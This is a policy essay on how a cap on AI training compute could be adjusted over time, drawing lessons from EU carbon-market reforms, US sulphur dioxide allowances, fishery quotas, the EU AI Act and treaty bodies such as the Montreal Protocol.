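In July 2012 the European Commission asked lawmakers to confirm that it could delay auctions of carbon allowances, and in November it proposed to hold back 900 million of them until 2019 and 2020. On 16 April 2013 the European Parliament rejected the plan by 334 votes to 315. Opponents argued that if politicians altered the supply once, firms would expect them to do it again. On 3 July the Parliament voted 344 to 311 for a narrower version that let the Commission change the timetable only once, in exceptional circumstances,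 and for no more than 900 million allowances. The first reduced auctions took place in March 2014.

The opponents were right about what would follow. In 2015 lawmakers put the 900 million allowances in the new reserve instead of returning them to the market, and in 2018 they decided that most of the allowances in the reserve would eventually become invalid.

| Change | Proposed | Adopted | First effect | Growth in algorithmic efficiency from proposal to effect, if *g* = 3 |
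|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of 900 million allowances | July 2012 | December 2013 | March 2014 | 6-fold |
| Market Stability Reserve | January 2014 | October 2015 | January 2019 | 243-fold |
| 2018 reform | July 2015 | March 2018 | January 2019 | 47-fold |
| Faster decline of the cap (4.3%) | July 2021 | May 2023 | January 2024 | 16-fold |
| Allowance sales for REPowerEU | May 2022 | February 2023 | July 2023 | 3.6-fold |
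| Higher limit before the reserve cancels allowances | April 2026 | November 2026 (Parliament's vote) | On entry into force | 2.1-fold |

The first four changes made allowances scarcer and took between 20 months and five years. The last two helped buyers of allowances and took about 14 and 8 months. Six cases are weak evidence, and the last two may have moved faster because high energy prices made them urgent. Still, a legislature that loosens faster than it tightens would do serious damage to a compute cap, because better algorithms already loosen the cap even without new legislation.

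REPowerEU was the EU's plan to stop using Russian fossil fuels after the invasion of Ukraine. The Commission first wanted to help pay for it by selling allowances from the reserve, many of which would otherwise have become invalid. Lawmakers instead raised €20 billion by selling a clean-technology fund's allowances and bringing forward sales that governments had planned for later in the decade. Because they had fixed the sum in euros, a lower carbon price meant selling more allowances, which pushed the price down further. A government that promised voters a fixed dividend from compute auctions would likewise be tempted to sell more allowances whenever the price fell.

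Pressure to loosen the main carbon market grew in early 2026. The price was already falling on news of a coming reform when the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told an industry summit on 11 February that the EU should be open to revising the scheme or at least postponing it. Allowances fell by as much as 8% the next day, to €72.18, according to Energy Connects' *EU Carbon Prices Plunge as Merz Signals Openness to Soften Rules* (2026). It was the biggest drop since May 2022, when the Commission proposed the REPowerEU sales. Across the roughly one billion allowances in circulation, the loss was about €6 billion. Soon after the fall, Merz called the scheme an "effective instrument", Argus Media reported. Two weeks later Italy wanted to suspend the scheme altogether, according to S&P Global's *EU carbon prices tumble as major states add to ETS reform calls* (2026).

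Germany mainly wanted relief for heavy industry. *Germany and ETS yes to softening no to dismantling* (2026), by the Polish think tank OSW, describes Germany's aim as keeping free allowances for longer. In October the Parliament voted by 474 to 82 to give industry more free allowances between 2026 and 2030, according to Votemap's *Certificate de emisii gratuite pentru industrie în perioada 2026–2030*. A compromise leaked in November contained further concessions, and environmental groups told Euronews that its provisions on free allowances and international credits could undermine the EU's 2040 climate target.

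Governments also argued over the second carbon market, for heating and road fuel, which they had already postponed from 2027 to 2028. This time Merz opposed delay. In November he wrote to the Commission's president, "I reject further changes," and asked her to give companies and households "planning certainty" (Clean Energy Wire, *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price*, 2026). Eight countries warned that another postponement would put investment in clean technology at risk (Euronews, *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market*, 2026).

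Even so, the EU has never reduced the number of tonnes covered by an allowance already in a firm's account. First-phase allowances expired, but firms knew that they would. Since then lawmakers have changed how many allowances they issue and when they sell them, but each one has always covered a full tonne. The United States, by contrast, tried reducing what existing allowances covered.

### The devaluation of sulphur dioxide allowances

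When Congress created the sulphur dioxide market in 1990, it defined an allowance as a "limited authorization" to emit that "does not constitute a property right", and it preserved the power of the United States to terminate or limit allowances. Congress also wrote the number of allowances into the law, at about 9 million a year from 2010, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not issue fewer on its own.

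By the early 2000s the EPA wanted much deeper cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions, because the gas forms fine particles that drift across state borders and damage lungs. President George W. Bush asked Congress for a lower cap, but the bill failed on a tied vote in a Senate committee on 9 March 2005. The next day the EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which raised the number of allowances that power stations in much of the eastern United States had to surrender per ton (the surrender ratio) without changing the number of allowances issued.

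| Year printed on the allowance | Allowances needed per ton | Tons covered by one allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 or earlier | 1 | 1 |
| 2010 to 2014 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2015 or later | 2.86 | 0.35 |

The EPA let companies keep the full value of allowances they had already saved, but devalued those for later years. This gave companies a strong reason to save more of the early allowances. The price of an allowance rose from around $700 to about $1,600 by December 2005, partly because natural gas was expensive after Hurricane Katrina and power companies burned more coal. It then fell to roughly $300 by mid-2008 as gas got cheaper and companies installed equipment to remove sulphur.

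On 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule in *North Carolina v. EPA*. The judges found, among other faults, that the EPA had no authority to limit the allowances. Congress had preserved that power for "the United States" but had not given it to the agency in the part of the law the EPA relied on. The price of allowances fell by more than half within days. In December the court let the rule stand until the EPA could replace it, so the higher ratios took effect in 2010 under a rule known to be temporary.

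The EPA's replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule of July 2011, created new allowances for each state, and companies could not use the old ones to comply with it. Traders had seen the draft a year before, and old allowances sold for $2 at the EPA's auction in March 2011 and for less than $1 in 2012. A company that had saved 10,000 of them in December 2005 would have seen their value drop from $16 million to under $10,000. Further litigation, including a Supreme Court case, delayed the replacement until January 2015, almost ten years after the first rule.

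Emissions from the power stations fell by about half between 2005 and 2010, giving the public cleaner air. Companies that had cut emissions early and saved their allowances lost money as a result of the legal confusion. They had little prospect of compensation because allowances were not property.

### What a compute allowance should promise

A compute regulator might also want to raise the surrender ratio for saved allowances, since dividing each one by *g* every year stops its effective compute from growing. The sulphur case doesn't count against this if the shrinkage is part of the allowance from the beginning. A laboratory that buys an allowance knowing it will lose 9% a month pays less for it and gets what it paid for, whereas the EPA changed the ratio fifteen years after Congress created the sulphur market, without clear authority to do so.

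The statute should therefore name the body that may change the cap or the ratio and state the limits of that power. It should also leave out the number of allowances, or the regulator will end up improvising as the EPA did.

The law may treat an allowance as property in a dispute between private parties but not against the government that issued it. Under California's regulations, carbon allowances are not property, which protects the state when it changes the rules. In a 2012 case about stolen EU allowances, the English High Court treated them as property, so the victim could recover their value from the firm that had bought them from the thief. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Luxembourg could take back allowances, without compensation, from a steelmaker that had received them after it stopped production at a plant. A compute law could make the same distinction. Laboratories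 need to be able to borrow against allowances and sue anyone who steals them, but they should have no claim against the government when it revises the cap according to the published rules.

Allowances that last only a few months would prevent most of these disputes by limiting how many laboratories can save. Suppose the regulator normally auctions 2,500 allowances a quarter, laboratories have saved 600, and new evidence of danger persuades it to halve the quarter's training to 1,250. It can auction 650 and cancel none of the saved allowances. If laboratories had saved 3,000, training could exceed the target by 1,750 even with no auction, unless the regulator cancelled allowances that people had paid for.

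In an emergency the government might still have to cancel allowances. A fair rule would refund what the holder paid at auction, without interest or lost profits, and pay nothing for free allowances or to a laboratory whose own violation caused the emergency. Refunding the 600 allowances at $1.5 million each would cost at most $900 million. Bidders would offer a little more for allowances that carried this right to a refund, so the government would recover some of the cost in advance.

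The regulator could also sell shares of the cap instead of fixed amounts. New Zealand made this change in its fisheries. In 1986 it gave fishing companies permanent rights to a fixed number of tonnes, so the government had to buy rights back whenever it wanted a smaller catch. Scientists then found far fewer orange roughy than they had expected. Facing a large bill, the government converted the rights into percentages of the total catch in 1990. A laboratory that owned 5% of the compute cap for ten years would get 500 allowances when the cap was 10,000 and about 167 after a threefold cut, and the regulator would not have to cancel allowances or pay refunds. The laboratory could plan around its share of the industry's training compute, but not around a fixed amount. But long-lived shares would entrench today's leaders, who would also gain from every loosening of the cap for a decade and would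 lobby for it.

### Legislatures

A legislature has the best claim to decide how fast AI should advance, but the EU needed almost eight months to change one number in its carbon market reserve, despite broad support and pressure from high energy prices. The Commission proposed the change on 1 April, and the Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 15 September, according to Votemap. Governments agreed on theirs eight days later, according to the Council of the EU's *Marktstabilitätsreserve* (2026). The October deal postponed one question, whether the new limit should gradually fall, until the wider review of the scheme, The Brussels Times reported.

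In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). At the end of November he added that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold, and that small developers could least afford the cost of complying (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

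Sacks has a point about "eventually", because cheaper chips will bring small developers above 10²⁵ FLOP. But with *g* = 3, in a little over four years a run of that size would match what 10²⁷ FLOP achieves today. People who agree on these figures could therefore still disagree about which way to move the threshold. It has to rise if the bill is meant to cover only the leading companies, and fall if it is meant to cover models as capable as today's best.

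Safety advocates attacked the same bill as too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill falls well short of a rival, the FRONTIER Act, and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the bill within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said some ideas, such as those in its chief executive's essay on pacing AI, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language.

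The threshold in that bill would only determine which developers have extra duties. In an allowance market, raising or lowering a cap of 10,000 by a tenth would create or remove allowances worth $1.5 billion at the usual price, and a handful of companies would gain or lose nearly all of that value.

### Agencies with delegated power

The EU's AI Act already lets an executive body change a compute threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities", so its developer must test it and report serious incidents. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can amend that threshold to keep up with the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend to six, and they can also withdraw the power.

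The Commission is not known to have used this power by December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force. At *g* = 3, algorithms would have become 13 times as efficient in that time. Even a quick procedure can go unused, so a compute law should set a date for each revision.

The Commission may have good reasons to wait. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. It also warns that the right number depends on the regulation's aims as well as on science, and acknowledges that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

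Changing the threshold in the AI Act alters who must do paperwork and testing, whereas changing a cap would alter how much training an entire industry may do. American courts would scrutinize an agency that claimed this power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not limit carbon dioxide by shifting power generation from coal to cleaner sources without clear permission from Congress. A clause that let an agency "adjust the cap as appropriate" might not be clear enough. A clause that required the agency to divide the cap by measured efficiency growth each quarter, within stated limits, would be easier to defend.

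### A central bank for compute

Economists have proposed giving control of carbon caps to an independent board similar to a central bank. In the United States, the Lieberman–Warner climate bill of 2007 would have created a Carbon Market Efficiency Board, which could have let firms borrow more allowances from future years if prices rose too far. The bill failed in the Senate in 2008. After the EU's long argument over the 900 million allowances, Grosjean and colleagues asked whether Europe should delegate similar decisions. Their paper, *After monetary policy, climate policy* (2016), compared options ranging from a fixed adjustment rule to an authority with wide discretion.

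The case for delegating control of the cap to a board comes from work by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977. A government may sincerely promise low inflation but, once workers have agreed their wages, be tempted to raise inflation to boost employment. Workers foresee this and demand higher wages from the start. A government that promises a strict compute cap has a similar problem. Once laboratories have bought chips worth billions of dollars, idle data centres look like waste and the government is tempted to loosen the cap. Laboratories that expect this will buy the chips despite the cap, which makes the government more likely to give in. A board whose members serve long terms and do not face voters can more credibly refuse to loosen the cap.

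Central banks also have a target that outsiders can check. In Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target, and a committee of the Bank of England meets eight times a year to set the interest rate that should achieve it. For compute, the legislature could choose the yearly growth it wants in effective compute, *h*, and the board could measure *g* and set the cap. That would leave the political choice with politicians. But statisticians can measure inflation much more precisely than *g*, and with estimates ranging from 2 to 50, a board could justify almost any cap.

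The board's decisions would also be worth a lot of money to anyone who learned them early. If the board divided a cap of 10,000 by four instead of the expected three, laboratories would get 2,500 allowances instead of 3,333. With a price elasticity of 0.5, the price would be 78% higher. A laboratory with 1,000 saved allowances would gain about $1.2 billion, even if each would have been worth only $1.5 million under the expected decision. Most people who understand training well enough to serve on the board have worked for the laboratories or might want to, so the law would have to forbid members from owning shares in them and from joining them for some years after leaving the board.

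In the United States, a commission's independence from the president is uncertain. Since 2025, President Trump has dismissed members of several commissions that Congress designed to be independent.

### A treaty body

If the cap is international, countries must decide together how to change it. The first period of the Kyoto Protocol ended in 2012, and governments agreed on an amendment that set new emission limits for 2013 to 2020. Three-quarters of the parties had to ratify it, and it took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

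Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, countries must ratify an amendment to add a chemical, but they can speed up the phase-out of one already listed without ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the faster schedule by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Countries could likewise ratify the cap in a compute treaty once and let a council revise the number.

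Voting is little use when only two members matter. A critic faults Plan A for having no decision procedures, and thinks it has none because a rule acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and neither would give other countries the deciding vote. The critic contrasts the plan with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures exist so that power does not decide every case. Threats against each other's data centres would also deter less reliably than nuclear weapons, because radar can detect a missile launch, while governments would learn of an AI danger from experts who disagree with one another.

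One of the plan's writers defended case-by-case bargaining but added that the team would gladly adopt a better design. Such bargaining may be good enough for a first agreement, but allowance holders need to know what happens when it fails. Negotiators could at least agree on a default formula that sets next year's cap if the two governments have not settled it by, say, 1 October. If the default is to keep the old cap, then at *g* = 3 effective compute triples, and whichever government wants faster progress can get it by refusing to agree. If the formula instead divides the cap by measured efficiency growth, a government that wants faster progress has to persuade the other. Both would have to trust the measurement, though, and if they disagree about *g*, they could deadlock over the index too.

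### How much to leave to a formula

A formula can change the cap every quarter without a meeting, and politicians' remarks do not shift expectations about the cap unless people expect politicians to repeal the formula. As with an automatic reserve, most lobbying would move to the drafting of the law, and some to the yearly measurement of *g*, which outsiders can check. But any error in the formula recurs until someone overrides it. People with discretion can respond to discoveries that nobody foresaw when drafting the law, but laboratories can also lobby them.

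A government could let the formula set the cap in ordinary quarters and allow a board to depart from it within fixed limits if the board publishes its reasons. The board might be able to tighten the cap from the next quarter, while any loosening beyond the formula would require a vote of the legislature and a year's notice. A laboratory that overbuilt in the hope of a looser cap would then have to pay for idle chips for at least a year. Another reason to make loosening harder is that an overly strict cap would do less lasting harm than a dangerous model that nobody could recall.

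Investors would charge laboratories more to finance data centres, because sudden changes to the cap could come in only one direction. A government that wants to slow the industry down may accept that cost. A government that mainly wants steady, predictable growth would do better to require the same notice for changes in both directions and to rely on the per-run ceiling in an emergency.
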